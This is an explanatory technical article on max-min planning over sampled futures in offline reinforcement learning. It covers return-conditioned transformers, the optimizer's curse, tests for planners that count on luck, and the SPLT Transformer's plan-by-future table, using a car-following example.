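# Max-min planning over sampled futures in offline reinforcement learning

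## Planning from recorded data: the background

Max-min planning is a cautious way for a program to decide what to do next. The planner generates several plans and, for each one, samples several ways the world might respond. It scores each plan by its worst sampled outcome and chooses the plan with the highest score. The rule is of most interest in offline reinforcement learning, because there the planner learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try out a plan before the result counts.

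Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards how to act. At each step, an agent, here a computer program, observes a state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is a rule for picking actions from states, and the agent tries to find one that collects as much reward as possible over time.

### A car that may or may not brake

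A small driving problem from *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates these terms and will serve as the running example. The agent controls a car that follows another along a straight line. In half of all runs, the lead car brakes hard at the last possible moment, stops just short of the 70-metre mark, and then drives on. In the other half, it immediately accelerates to maximum speed and holds that speed. Nothing the agent can observe beforehand indicates which will happen.

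The state consists of four numbers, the position and velocity of each car. The action is the follower's acceleration, between −1 and 1 metre per second squared. Neither car can exceed 10 metres per second or reverse. The reward at each step is the distance the follower covers in that step, with a penalty of 100 for a collision. A run ends after ten seconds or at a collision.

The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, usually with later rewards discounted:

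R_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Leave the discount out and the stakes are easy to read off. A follower that holds top speed behind a lead car that races away covers close to 100 metres and earns close to 100. If the lead car brakes instead, the same driving ends in a crash near the 70-metre mark and a return of about −30.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would learn by trial and error, sometimes tailgating and crashing, then adjusting after each penalty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline problem as building the best possible policy from a static set of recorded transitions (state, action, reward, next state), with no contact with the environment until deployment. The controller or person that produced the recordings is called the behaviour policy. In the car problem, it is a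 mixture of automatic car-following controllers that together recorded about 100,000 steps. Some are timid, and others are aggressive enough to hit the car in front occasionally.

People accept the restriction to recorded data because letting a partially trained policy act in the real world is often worse. A driving policy that learned on public roads would risk crashes. Levine and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where clinicians hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat patients and would not allow a partially trained one to do so. But hospitals have years of treatment histories, in which the physicians' decisions serve as the recorded actions.

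The drawback is that the agent has to answer "what if" questions it can't check. To do better than the behaviour policy it must act differently, and the recordings contain little information about what happens then. This problem is called distributional shift, because a model trained on one distribution of situations has to work on another. Levine and colleagues show how much this can hurt, using a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues. Even if the recordings include the correct action at every state, a learner with an error rate of ε per step has a best available guarantee on its number of mistakes that grows like H²ε over a run of H steps. If the learner could act for itself and get corrections on the states it reached, the guarantee would grow like Hε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, these expressions give 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes. The gap arises because a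 small mistake takes the agent to unfamiliar states, where it makes more mistakes.

### Two sequence models of 2021

The standard offline methods before 2021 mostly learned a value function, an estimate of the future return from each state and action, and added some form of pessimism to avoid overestimating returns. In 2021 two groups at Berkeley and their collaborators instead trained the transformer, the neural network behind modern language models, on recorded trajectories as though they were sentences. A transformer predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it.

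Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, predict only actions. The trick is to tell the network how well the run went on to do:

1. For every step in the recordings, add up all rewards from that step to the end of the run. This is the return-to-go.
2. Write each run as a sequence of triples: return-to-go, state, action.
3. Train the transformer to predict each recorded action from the current state and return-to-go and a window of recent steps.
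4. At deployment, choose a target return, for instance one that an expert would earn, and feed it in along with the starting state.
5. Carry out the action that the network outputs, subtract the reward just received from the target, add the new state to the history, and repeat until the run ends.

So the network learns what drivers did in runs that went on to earn 90, and at deployment the user requests 90. Chen and colleagues illustrate the appeal of this approach with a shortest-path problem. They train the network only on random walks through a graph, and when they request the highest returns, it produces shortest paths. On a harder task, where the agent must pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later, training on 10,000 random runs gave a success rate of 94.6%. The rate for conservative Q-learning (CQL), then the leading value-based method, was 13.3%.

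*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced Trajectory Transformer at about the same time as Decision Transformer. Trajectory Transformer predicts states, actions, rewards and returns-to-go. Because it predicts how the environment will respond, which Decision Transformer does not, it is a simulator as well as a policy, and a planner can search through its predictions.

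1. Cut the range of every quantity into 100 bins, so that each number becomes one of 100 symbols. A step of the car problem takes seven symbols: four for the state and one each for action, reward and return-to-go.
2. Train the transformer to predict each symbol from the ones before it.
3. At deployment, feed in the last few steps and let the network extend them in many different ways.
4. After each imagined step, score every extension by the reward it has collected so far plus its predicted return-to-go. Keep the best 256 and drop the rest.
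5. Continue for 15 imagined steps, carry out the first action of the best-scoring trajectory, observe what really happens, and plan again.

Steps 3 to 5 are a version of beam search, which language software uses to find likely sentences by keeping the most probable sequences. Trajectory Transformer instead keeps the most rewarding sequences among those to which the network assigns a reasonably high probability. By default, the search draws actions from the 20 most likely bins but takes only the most likely value for each part of the next state, so it considers one predicted response to each candidate action. Looser settings allow several responses to each action, and the score then ranks the lead car's behaviour along with the follower's.

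Both systems did well on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded control tasks scored so that 100 matches an expert. Janner and colleagues compared average scores over nine datasets of simulated walking and running. Trajectory Transformer reached 78.9 in its better variant, CQL 77.6, Decision Transformer 74.7, and plain imitation of the recordings 47.7. However, Trajectory Transformer was slow, taking up to several seconds to choose an action when the history grew long.

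These scores need a caveat because, as Villaflor and colleagues point out, the D4RL tasks are mainly deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state leads to the same result. There, a high recorded return is good evidence that the actions were good. But behind a car that brakes half the time, a high return may only be evidence that the car didn't brake. This is how these planners become over-optimistic. Chen and colleagues partly anticipated this problem and suggested, as future work, conditioning on a distribution of returns in random settings.

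Researchers have largely moved on from both systems. In late 2026 they mostly plan with diffusion models, which turn noise into a whole trajectory by gradual refinement, or by searching through pretrained world models, while a smaller line of work still tries to fix Decision Transformer. The newer methods have the same difficulty as the old ones. *DPDP* (An and Zhou, 2026) notes that a high-return sample from a diffusion planner describes one possible continuation, and that its return does not estimate the value of its first action across all possible outcomes. The planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) needs only 9 imagined rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for its strongest rival, but its world model also predicts a single outcome for each plan.

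### Latent variables and variational autoencoders

To generate several futures for one plan, a model needs something to vary. This is usually a latent variable, a quantity that helps explain the data but that nobody recorded. One example is the lead driver's intention. The recordings contain positions and speeds but not whether the driver is about to brake, yet a model with a two-valued latent variable could account for them simply.

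The variational autoencoder, or VAE, is a common way to learn such a switch without labels. It consists of two networks. The encoder takes a complete recorded example d, say several seconds of driving, and outputs probabilities q(z|d) for the values of a latent variable z. The decoder takes a value of z and tries to reproduce the example. Training adjusts both so as to raise the right-hand side of

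log p(d) ≥ E[log p(d|z)] − KL(q(z|d) ‖ p(z)).

The left-hand side is the log-probability that the model gives to the data, which is hard to compute directly. The first term on the right is high when the decoder reproduces the example well from the encoder's z. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's probabilities are from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior. If training keeps these distributions close, one can then discard the encoder, pick a z from the prior, and have the decoder turn it into something that resembles the data.

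For planning, the decoder can receive the recent history as well as z, so that it produces continuations of the present situation. A powerful decoder such as a transformer often learns to ignore z, and then all the futures it generates are the same. The usual remedy is to multiply the divergence term by a weight β below 1, so that the encoder can pass more information through z. Villaflor and colleagues found values of β between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. They also make z discrete, with a handful of possible values, so that a planner can try them all. Their SPLT Transformer uses one such variable to select a candidate plan and another to select a future.

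### Two reasons a prediction can miss

Suppose the model predicts that the lead car will speed up, and it brakes. There are two quite different explanations.

The first is environment randomness. In the car problem, even a perfect model would give braking a 50% probability from the follower's point of view, and another million recorded runs would not improve that prediction. This randomness depends on what the agent can observe. The lead driver presumably knows what is coming, and a radio link between the cars would give the follower that information.

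The second is model error, where the prediction is wrong about how the world works. If the recorded controllers hardly ever drove at full speed three metres behind another car, the model's predictions for that situation are guesswork. More recordings of it would help.

*Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction error to detect when a Decision Transformer has strayed from familiar situations. The cause of a single error is unclear, because errors also depend on how random the environment is and how well the predictor fits. An error of 0.05 may therefore be unremarkable on one dataset and alarming on another. The method measures typical errors on recordings held back from training, and gives a warning only when the average error over a recent stretch exceeds the 95th percentile of those errors.

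Model error and environment randomness also call for different kinds of caution. Most pessimism in offline reinforcement learning addresses model error by keeping the agent near situations that the recordings cover. Max-min planning, as Villaflor and colleagues use it, addresses environment randomness. It doesn't protect well against model error, because it takes the worst case only over futures that the model can generate. If the model never learned that lead cars brake, the planner will follow them too closely.

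### Choosing by the worst case

Number the candidate plans i and the imagined futures j, and write R_ij for the return of plan i if future j comes about. The max-min rule chooses the plan that attains

max_i min_j R_ij

which means: for each plan find the lowest return over all futures, then take the plan for which that lowest return is highest.

Some made-up numbers for the car problem illustrate the rule. Tailgating at top speed returns 100 if the lead car speeds away and −30 if it brakes. Hanging back returns 90 and 65. The max-min rule selects hanging back because its worst case is 65 rather than −30. A max-max rule, which scores each plan by its best future, selects tailgating. The mean rule, which averages over the futures, agrees with max-min here because hanging back averages 77.5 and tailgating averages 35. If the crash penalty falls from 100 to 10, tailgating returns 100 or 60,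 for an average of 80, and the mean rule switches to it. The max-min rule still selects hanging back because its worst case of 65 is better than 60.

John von Neumann proved the central theorem about max-min choices in 1928, for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald applied the idea to decisions under uncertainty, treating nature as the opponent and recommending the procedure with the smallest maximum risk. Programmers began using it in games around 1950. A chess program, for example, is designed on the assumption that it will make its own best move and the opponent will make the most damaging reply.

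Max-min planning over sampled futures is stricter than Wald's criterion in that it takes the worst case over chance events. Wald defined risk as expected loss, so his criterion averages over chance events and takes the worst case only over facts the statistician doesn't know. If the 50% chance of braking is known, his criterion reduces to the mean rule.

The comparison with chess is also limited. In chess, pessimism is accurate because the opponent is looking for the most damaging reply. Villaflor and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Ozair and colleagues with a variant of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. When the variant treated the other chess player as an unknown part of the environment, it played far worse than with the usual two-player search. A lead car isn't trying to make anyone crash, so the case for planning as if it were depends on how bad a crash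 would be and how often the caution is unnecessary.

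## How to tell whether a planner is counting on luck

A planner that gets lucky can look just like a good one over a few runs. Villaflor and colleagues show where a planner relies on luck, using an example small enough to work through by hand.

### An example with five states

The agent starts in one state and has two actions. Action a1 leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth −10, with equal chance. Action a2 leads to a state worth 6 or a state worth 4, also with equal chance. The run then ends. The recordings come from a policy that picks each action half the time, so each of the four outcomes makes up about a quarter of the data.

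| Action | Better outcome | Worse outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| a2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose Trajectory Transformer has learned all this perfectly. Of the four trajectories it can generate, its beam search ranks a1 followed by the state worth 10 highest, so the planner takes a1. The search has treated the outcome of the coin toss as if the planner could choose it, but half the time the planner gets −10. Villaflor and colleagues note in their conference slides that standard reinforcement learning averages over the environment's branches, robust methods take the minimum, and naive beam search comes close to taking the maximum.

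A narrower search doesn't solve this. If the planner follows only the most likely response to each action, its choice depends on which of two equally likely outcomes the network gives a slightly higher probability. More recordings wouldn't help either, because the model is already right. The problem comes entirely from the environment's randomness and how the planner handles it.

Plan a2 scores higher under both the mean rule (5 to 0) and the max-min rule (4 to −10). The example is therefore evidence against the max-max rule, but it gives no reason to prefer worst cases to averages. The mean and max-min rules rank two plans differently only when the plan with the higher average has the lower worst-case return, as tailgating did once the crash penalty fell to 10.

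### Requesting a return

Decision Transformer imagines no futures, yet it makes the same mistake. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what such a network learns if it has unlimited data. Among all the recorded runs that passed through state s and went on to earn return g, it learns how often the agent took each action a. Bayes' rule turns that frequency into

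P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

Here β(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, and P(g | s, a) is the probability that return g follows. The denominator is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to one. So the network picks an action with probability proportional to how often the behaviour policy took it multiplied by how often it led to exactly the requested return.

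If we request a return of 10, the highest in the recordings, action a1 gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a2 gets 0.5 × 0 = 0. The calculation doesn't include the −10 return, so the network always takes a1. It would do so even if the behaviour policy had tried a1 in only one run out of a hundred, because a1's weight would be 0.005 and a2's would still be 0.

Requesting a return of 6 or 4 would produce a2, but the user would have to know that in advance. The natural request is 5, the best average return any policy can achieve here. No recorded run returned 5, though, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and the network interpolates. Villaflor and colleagues describe the same dilemma for driving, where a high request leads to aggressive behaviour and a low one fails to take advantage when the road is clear. Some later methods, such as ESPER, change what the network is conditioned on.

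### The highest of many noisy estimates

A planner can also be too optimistic in a world without chance events. Suppose its estimates of the plans are right on average but each contains some random error. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate favors plans whose errors are positive, so the chosen plan's estimate is probably too high. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, traces the name for this effect to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

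Suppose all the plans are equally good and the errors in their estimated returns are independent and normally distributed. Among eight plans, the one with the highest estimate will look, on average, about 1.4 standard deviations better than it is. If eight ways of following the lead car would each return 70, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will be about 84. With 256 plans, the overestimate is about 2.8 standard deviations.

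The curse weakens when some plans really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three alternatives. If the true values are equal, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. If they are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, it is only 0.07. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so the curse weakens more slowly than first reported.

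When all the plans are equally good, this bias makes the result fall short of the estimate but doesn't lead to a worse choice. It does harm when some estimates are noisier than others, because a noisier estimate is more likely to be the highest. In offline reinforcement learning, the noisiest estimates tend to belong to plans that lead away from the recordings, so the bias pushes the planner towards the situations where it has the least data.

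The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed is Bayesian. It moves each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it, and moves noisy estimates further. In the simplest version, with a prior average m, true values that vary around m with variance τ² and errors with variance σ², the corrected estimate is

m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If m is 70 and both standard deviations are 10, an estimate of 84 becomes 77.

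This correction would not help in the five-state example, where the estimates contain no error. The max-min rule replaces the maximum over futures with a minimum, but it doesn't remove the curse. It still takes a maximum over plans, so it favours plans whose worst case the model has overestimated. If the errors differ between futures, the minimum also lowers every score, which can hide this bias but doesn't remove it.

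### Chess with the opponent left out

Villaflor and colleagues based their warning on a chess experiment that shows how this optimism can affect a strong planner. In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021), Ozair, Li and colleagues trained several planners on about 3.5 million recorded games. Each planner then played 200 games, half of them as white, against the chess engine Stockfish 10, which had 15 seconds per move.

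Two of the planners were versions of MuZero. The first planned over both sides' moves. The second planned only over its own moves and learned to predict the position at its next turn directly, as if its move determined the opponent's reply. It performed much worse than the first.

More search normally makes a chess program stronger, but this planner played worse when it simulated more continuations per move. When Ozair and colleagues tripled the training from 200,000 to 600,000 steps, the planner's win rate with 1,200 simulations per move fell at every Stockfish strength they tried. They attribute the failure to a model that doesn't properly account for the unseen opponent's choices.

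A planner likely counts on luck because its own later moves imply the opponent's reply. Suppose players in the recordings captured a queen on a certain square only after the opponent had blundered it there. A search that includes the sequence "advance the pawn, then capture the queen" implicitly assumes that blunder. The more sequences it tries, the more plans it finds that depend on such blunders.

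Ozair and colleagues' own planner learns a set of discrete codes for what the opponent might do, and its search alternates between the planner's moves and these codes. One term in the search determines how it selects a code:

- For a cooperative environment, the search adds the code's value to the planner, so it leans towards helpful replies.
- For a neutral environment, it leaves the value out and follows the learned probabilities.
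- For an adversarial environment, it subtracts the value and leans towards harmful replies.

With the adversarial setting, the planner played as well as two-player MuZero, although it never received the opponent's moves as such. It played worse with the neutral setting, where extra search didn't seem to help.

That last result is weaker evidence for pessimism than it looks. The neutral search plans for the average opponent in the recordings, who were people of widely varying skill, but Stockfish at its higher levels is much stronger than most of them. Some of the benefit of assuming the worst probably came from this mismatch. The failure of the single-player version is better evidence, because it shows the effect of leaving out the other side's choices altogether.

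### When the optimism does no harm

If each action has only one possible result, the best and worst cases are the same, and a planner can't count on luck. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022) describes a version of MuZero that first predicts the effect of its action and then branches over chance outcomes according to their probabilities. In Go, it only matched ordinary MuZero, and its model learned a single outcome. In 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random, it was much stronger than ordinary MuZero. In backgammon, its model learned 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice.

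Optimism can also be harmless in a random world if luck affects every plan equally. If good weather adds 10 to the return of every route, the route with the highest best-case return also has the highest average return. Optimism does harm when plans differ in how much they depend on luck, as a1 and a2 do.

For return conditioning, Brandfonbrener and colleagues turn this into a theorem. It considers runs of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and has three conditions:

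1. From every starting state, the behaviour policy earns exactly the requested return with probability at least α.
2. For every state and action, there is one normal result, and the environment departs from it with probability at most ε.
3. The request falls by the amount of each reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer.

The average return then falls short of the request by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

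If ε is zero, the policy earns the return the user requests, provided that the recordings contain such returns. If ε is above zero, the bound on the shortfall depends heavily on the ratio of ε to α. For example, a run might last 10 steps and have a highest possible return of 10, in an environment that departs from its usual behavior once in a thousand steps (ε = 0.001). If one recorded run in ten earned the requested return (α = 0.1), the shortfall is at most 1.2. If only one in a hundred did (α = 0.01), the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the highest possible return. When the requested return is about as rare as a lucky accident, luck may explain most of the runs that earned it.

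So a nearly deterministic world isn't enough. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with ε set to 0.01, a safe action always returns 0.99, while a gamble returns 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. If the user requests a return of 1, the policy gambles every time and averages 0.01. Requesting 0.99 would avoid this. In another example, no request works. A good action returns 1 with probability 0.99, but the behaviour policy takes it only 1% of the time. The rest of the time it takes a bad action, which returns 1 with probability 0.01. If the user requests 1, the two actions get equal weight (0.01 × 0.99 and 0.99 × 0.01), and the policy averages 0.5, although always taking the good action would average 0.99. The only other return in the data is 0, and requesting that gives a worse result.

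The theorem doesn't limit how random the starting state is, which makes sense because the agent observes that state before it acts. If the follower learned by radio at the start whether the lead car would brake, the randomness in the car problem would be harmless in the same way. The user would still have to request a lower return in runs with braking, since no follower can earn close to 100 then.

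A low score alone is not evidence that a return-conditioned policy is counting on luck, because such a policy can also fail when the dynamics are deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded a random walk on a plane with deterministic dynamics, where a small goal region gives a reward of 1 per step and a larger ring around it gives -1. The walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so few if any recordings had a positive total reward, and the return-conditioned methods never learned to get one.

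### Tests to run on a planner

The most direct test is to record the predicted return before each run, compare it with the return earned, and average the difference over many runs. The predicted return is either the planner's estimate for its chosen plan or the return that the user requests. In the five-state example, beam search predicts 10 and averages 0. The mean rule predicts 5 and averages 5. The max-min rule predicts 4 and averages 5, and a cautious planner should underestimate slightly like this. The returns from a1 have a standard deviation of 10, so the average of 25 runs has a standard error of 2, which is small enough to detect a gap of 10.

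The individual results help to identify the cause. If some runs match the prediction and others fall far below it, as with returns of 10 and −10, the planner is probably counting on chance events. If nearly all runs fall somewhat short, the optimizer's curse or a lack of relevant recordings is more likely. A second model, trained on different recordings, can help to separate these two by re-scoring the winning plans, averaging over futures. Its random errors will be mostly unrelated to those of the first model, so if the scores drop from around 84 to around 70, the optimizer's curse is the likely cause. If both models give high scores but the actual returns are lower, both may lack the same relevant data.

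This comparison requires a simulator or a supervised trial, which offline reinforcement learning often lacks. Checking the model's predictions against held-out recordings cannot replace it. The model in the five-state example would pass that check perfectly, because the optimism arises only when the planner makes its choice.

Another test, which needs only the model, is to generate, say, 100 futures while holding the chosen plan fixed, and check where the planner's estimate falls among their returns. An estimate near the average is reasonable, but one above 95 of the 100 returns means the planner has scored the plan by a lucky future. When there are only two outcomes, as in the five-state example, the estimate should be compared with the average instead, because half the futures of a1 return 10.

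This test can mislead if the tester fixes a list of accelerations instead of a policy, which can react. A follower that keeps accelerating after the lead car brakes will crash in the model even if the real one would have slowed down. A list of later actions can also reveal the future, as in chess, if the model uses them to fill in earlier states. The result is also ambiguous if all 100 futures are the same, because the world may be deterministic or the model may have learned to ignore its latent variable. The tester can investigate by checking whether outcomes differed in the recordings when the agent took similar actions in similar situations.

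The last test keeps the model and the candidate plans the same but scores each plan first by its maximum over futures, then by its average, then by its minimum. Ozair and colleagues make much the same change by switching a term in their search. If collisions become rarer when the minimum replaces the maximum, the planner was counting on luck. If the average prevents them just as well, max-min planning may be more cautious than the problem requires. If the failure rate doesn't change, either chance has little to do with the failures or the model never generates the futures that cause them.

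When the rule is hard to change, an easier test is to vary the amount of search. A planner that gets worse as it searches more, as the single-player chess program did, is probably finding luckier futures rather than better plans. Trajectory Transformer also crashed in the car problem when its search was looser.

A test should record the average return along with the failure rate, because a planner can avoid collisions by never moving the car. It also needs enough runs. If 100 runs produce no crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

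## Building the planner: two models and a table of plans against futures

To replace the maximum over futures with a minimum, a planner needs a model that separates its own actions from the behaviour of its environment. Trajectory Transformer uses one network to predict both actions and states, so the search can't hold the follower's behaviour fixed while it varies the lead car's.

Villaflor and colleagues therefore train two models on the same recordings for the SPLT (SeParated Latent Trajectory) Transformer. One generates the agent's behaviour and the other generates the world's response. Villaflor's doctoral thesis, *Offline Learning for Stochastic Multi-Agent Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), describes each part of the method.

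### Two encoders and two decoders

Training uses segments of the recordings. Each segment contains the states and actions from step t to step t+K, and four transformers process it.

| Network | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Policy encoder | The whole segment | Policy code z^π |
| World encoder | The whole segment | World code z^w |
| Policy decoder | States and actions so far, plus z^π | Next action |
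| World decoder | States and actions so far, including the latest action, plus z^w | Next state, reward and remaining return |

The encoders read the whole segment, including its end. In the car problem, a segment might begin while the cars are driving at the same speed and end after the lead car has braked. The world encoder sees the braking, but the world decoder has to predict it from the earlier steps, and only the world code can give it information about the braking in advance. The decoder's predictions improve if the encoder uses one value of the code for segments with braking and another for segments without.

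Without a code, the decoder would have to give a single answer, and the one with the lowest squared error is the average of braking and accelerating. That average is a lead car moving at a middling speed, which never appears in the data. *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) reports this effect in models trained on traffic-camera recordings of a Californian highway. The predicted images of the surrounding cars became blurrier the further ahead the model predicted when it had no latent variable, but stayed sharp when it had one. Changing the latent variable's value changed the predicted traffic.

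The policy code does the same for the follower, letting the policy decoder imitate one driving style at a time instead of averaging the recorded controllers, which ranged from timid to aggressive. Unlike Decision Transformer, this decoder receives no target return. Villaflor intends the policy code to stand for choices such as tailing a car closely or keeping a distance, and the world code for other drivers' intentions, such as whether an oncoming car will turn. The world code also has to cover events that no driver in view intends, such as a light changing or a car coming around a corner into sensor range.

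Each encoder averages its outputs over the segment into one vector, and a small network turns that vector into probabilities for the components of the code. In the experiments each component is one bit, so a two-bit code selects one of four plans and a three-bit code selects one of eight futures.

A small change in the encoder's weights usually doesn't change the sampled bit, so gradient-based training gets no useful gradient through it. The standard workaround is the straight-through estimator, which uses the sampled bit on the forward pass and computes gradients on the backward pass as though the network had used the probability instead.

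Villaflor and colleagues convert the decoder's code into a vector and add it to the embedding of every state and every action, rather than inserting it into the sequence as one more item. This makes it harder for the decoder to ignore the code, because every embedding it receives includes the code.

### The two training objectives

The policy model's training maximises

E[ Σ_k log p(a_(t+k) | s_t, a_t, …, s_(t+k), z^π) ] − β KL( q(z^π | segment) ‖ uniform )

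and the world model's training maximises

E[ Σ_k log p(s_(t+k+1), r_(t+k), R_(t+k+1) | s_t, a_t, …, s_(t+k), a_(t+k), z^w) ] − β KL( q(z^w | segment) ‖ uniform ).

The sums run over k from 1 to K, and the expectations are over codes drawn from the encoder. R_(t+k+1) is the remaining return, the discounted return-to-go from the next step. Both objectives are the VAE bound from the background section, applied once to actions and once to everything else, with the divergence weighted by β. The two models share no weights, and neither takes the other's code as input.

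Each decoder outputs the mean of a normal distribution with a variance fixed at 1. The log-probability is then minus half the squared error, plus a constant, so the decoders minimise squared error on data that Villaflor and colleagues rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. During training, the decoders predict from the recorded earlier steps rather than from their own earlier predictions. This makes the code less useful, because once the lead car has begun to brake, the recorded states already show it. The code helps mainly when the futures begin to diverge.

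The uniform prior treats every code as equally likely, and for a code of n bits the divergence works out to

KL = n log 2 − H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of the encoder's output. The penalty is zero when the encoder is completely undecided and reaches n log 2 when it is certain, which is about 2.08 for three bits. Subtracting it encourages the model to make use of all the combinations.

The size of β determines whether using a bit lowers the total loss. A fully informative bit adds a penalty of β × 0.69. At β = 1, the bit has to reduce the summed squared error over the segment by about 1.4 to offset that penalty, and early in a braking manoeuvre the two futures may not differ by that much. At β = 0.01, the top of the range that Villaflor and colleagues found effective, a reduction of 0.014 is enough. At β = 0.0001, the bottom of the range, the penalty is negligible.

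The prior is also the same in every state, so the planner still has eight world codes to try on an empty road, and several of them will probably decode to nearly the same future. The prior doesn't indicate how often each future happens, either. The max-min rule doesn't use that information, though a mean rule would.

### Filling the table

At deployment the encoders are no longer necessary, since the planner can try every code itself. It pairs each policy code i with each world code j and lets the two decoders take turns. The policy decoder supplies an action, the world decoder supplies the consequences, and both predictions join the history for the next turn. The score of the finished rollout is

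R_ij = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + … + γ^h r_(t+h) + γ^(h+1) R_(t+h+1),

where every quantity on the right is a prediction, h is the horizon, and the last term is the world decoder's estimate of the remaining return.

```
at every real time step:
    history = the last k observed steps, ending in the current state

    for every policy code i and world code j, all in one batch:
        trajectory = history
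        score = 0
        for step = 0, 1, ..., h:
            action = policy_decoder(trajectory, i)
            append action to trajectory
            state, reward, remaining = world_decoder(trajectory, j)
            append state to trajectory
            score = score + γ^step × reward
        R[i][j] = score + γ^(h+1) × remaining

    for every policy code i:
        worst[i] = smallest R[i][j] over all j

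    best = the i with the largest worst[i]
    carry out the first action of plan best
```

Both decoders use their mean predictions and add no noise. The codes are therefore the only source of variety, and the same history always produces the same table.

The table for the car problem might look like this, with made-up returns and two bits each for the plan and the future. The lead car's braking varies a little to show how a single cell can decide a row's score.

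| Plan | Lead car speeds away | Speeds away later | Brakes gently | Brakes hard | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00, tailgate | 100 | 98 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| 01, follow closely | 96 | 95 | 67 | −28 | −28 |
| 10, hang back | 90 | 89 | 66 | 65 | 65 |
| 11, crawl | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The rule selects plan 10. Plan 01 returns more than plan 10 in three of the four futures and loses because of the fourth.

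Villaflor describes the last step as taking the first action of the trajectory in the selected cell. Every cell in that row gives the same first action, because that action depends on the history and the policy code but not on the world code. This matters because the follower has to act before it finds out which future it is in.

Villaflor and colleagues needed at most four bits for each code in all the problems they tried, so the table has at most 16 plans and 16 futures. That makes 256 rollouts, an ordinary batch size for a graphics processor. For the driving tasks, they used 4 plans and 8 futures, or 32 rollouts. The public code, *SPLT transformer*, has separate training and planning scripts for each set of tasks and builds heavily on the code for Trajectory Transformer.

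### Holding each code fixed

The planner chooses a pair of codes once per rollout and keeps both until the horizon. In their conference slides, Villaflor and colleagues contrast this with a full step-wise tree search, in which the agent and the world branch again at every step. With 4 plans and 8 futures, the tree has 32 branches per step and 32^5 endings after five steps, or about 34 million. Fixed codes need only 32 five-step rollouts, or 160 turns of the two decoders. Over ten steps, the tree grows to about 10^15 endings, while the fixed codes need 320 turns. The number of turns grows linearly with the horizon, although each turn takes slightly longer as the history lengthens.

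A fixed world code can still describe a lead car that changes its behavior, because the encoder assigns a code to a whole segment. For example, one code can stand for "speeds up, then brakes". The number of codes limits how many such courses of events the model can distinguish. If the recordings contain twenty distinct ways for traffic to develop and the model has eight codes, some of those ways will share a code, and the decoder will average them or leave some out.

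A fixed code also makes the table inaccurate on the follower's side, but in a different way. The planner chooses again at every step and can abandon a plan that is going badly, but the table scores each plan as if the follower had to stay with it until the horizon. The scores therefore leave out the value of being able to switch plans, which probably makes the planner somewhat undervalue plans that are risky only if the driver persists with them.

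Villaflor kept the restriction in a later planner for dense traffic. If the agent could choose again among K modes of behaviour at each of T steps, there would be K^T plans to compare, while keeping one mode throughout gives only K. Fixed modes worked well in tests. Villaflor suspects this is because the model uses the same learned vector for a mode in every state, which encourages the mode to keep its meaning from one step to the next. SPLT's code vectors are also the same in every state. Letting the world choose a new code at each step would make the planner more pessimistic, and how much more is a question about the choice of futures.

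### Plans that react

Each row of the table is a policy. The policy decoder reads the predicted states as they come in, so a following car that hangs back brakes in the columns where the lead car brakes and speeds up in the others.

A planner that compared fixed lists of accelerations could not react to the lead car. To be safe if the lead car brakes, a list must include slowing down before the 70-metre mark, even in futures where the lead car is long gone. It would therefore return about 65 in every column, instead of 90 in some and 65 in others. The max-min score would be the same, because the worst case is 65 either way.

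The choice between fixed lists of actions and policies that respond to events matters when different futures call for different actions. Suppose that either the car in front will brake or a car behind is closing fast. Any list that holds its speed leads to a collision in the first future, and any list that brakes leads to one in the second. A policy that waits a moment and responds to what happens may avoid both. With fixed lists, every row the max-min rule could choose would contain a crash.

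The world decoder also reacts, since it reads each of the follower's actions before predicting the next state. If drivers in the recordings made room for merging cars, the model can predict that other drivers will too. Villaflor tested reactive prediction in the later planner on 200 episodes of merging into dense traffic. The planner completed 96.5% of the merges without an infraction or a long standstill when its predictions for the other cars responded to the plan, and 78.3% when they stayed fixed. That planner averages over futures, so these results support reactive prediction but not the max-min rule.

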